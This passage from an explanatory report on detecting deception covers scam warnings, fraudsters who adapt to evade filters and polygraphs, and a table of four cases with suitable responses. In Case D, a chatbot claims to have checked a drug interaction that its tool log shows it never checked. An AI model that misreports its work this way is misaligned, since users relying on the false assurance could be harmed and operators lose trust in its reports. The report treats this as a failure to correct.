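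The results of the *SCRIPTMIND* experiment on scam calls, described earlier, support giving users something they can check for themselves, although the experiment did not measure accusations of innocent people. The warning "This number is not on your bank's website" is better than "This message is probably a lie" because it tells the recipient how to find out the truth and does not accuse a sender who may have made a mistake.

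### Deceivers who adapt

Fraudsters change their messages when a detector starts to catch them. Ofcom's list of warning signs includes deliberate misspellings such as "0ne million d0llars", which people can read but a simple filter may miss. Polygraph subjects can also alter their body's response to a question with mental exercises such as silently counting backwards, according to IT World Canada. The National Research Council was most concerned about major security threats, who have the strongest reasons to learn such methods.

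A detector that catches 90% of existing scams may catch far fewer next month, because fraudsters can rewrite their messages until one gets through. Suppose a fraudster writes 20 versions of a message and the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. There is an 88% chance that at least one version gets through, and he can then send that version to everyone. He can also test messages on his own accounts, so a service should limit how quickly new accounts can send messages and should not show senders their scores.

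Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a bank account, a company registration or a verified identity, stays useful for longer. Honest people need to know why a system acted against them, so operators should keep the exact signals and weights secret but disclose the rule that the system applied.

Operators have to look for missed cases as well as false alarms. In the messaging example, only 100 of the 989,110 unflagged messages are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 to find one. Reports from victims and banks reveal missed cases with less effort, but they arrive late and are incomplete.

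### The four cases

Cases A to D need different responses because they differ in the strength of the evidence and the harm a mistake would do. In Case A, the system can act in stages as the evidence grows. Cases B and D need a quick response but no finding of dishonesty.

| Case | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the recruiter | His contact details do not match the employer's, he has sent the same offer to many people, and he asks for a fee or a passport | Whether the job exists, and whether he knows that it does not | Warn the worker at once and give her an independent way to reach the employer. Hold any payment and send the case for human review. If the employer denies the offer, remove it and alert the police. |
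| B: the bleach seller | Medical evidence contradicts his claim, and drinking the product can kill | Whether he believes the claim, which does not affect the danger | Warn buyers at once, hold orders and remove the offer as a dangerous product, without calling him a liar. Let him appeal to a person. |
| C: the health campaign | The pictures are accurate, and the captions say how rare the rash is | Whether someone is circulating the pictures without the captions | Leave the campaign alone. Judge any misleading copy separately. |
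| D: the chatbot | The tool log contains no record of a check | Whether the drugs interact, and why the chatbot claimed to have checked | Correct the claim before the user relies on it and direct her to a pharmacist. The operator should then fix the chatbot and contact other users who received the same assurance. |
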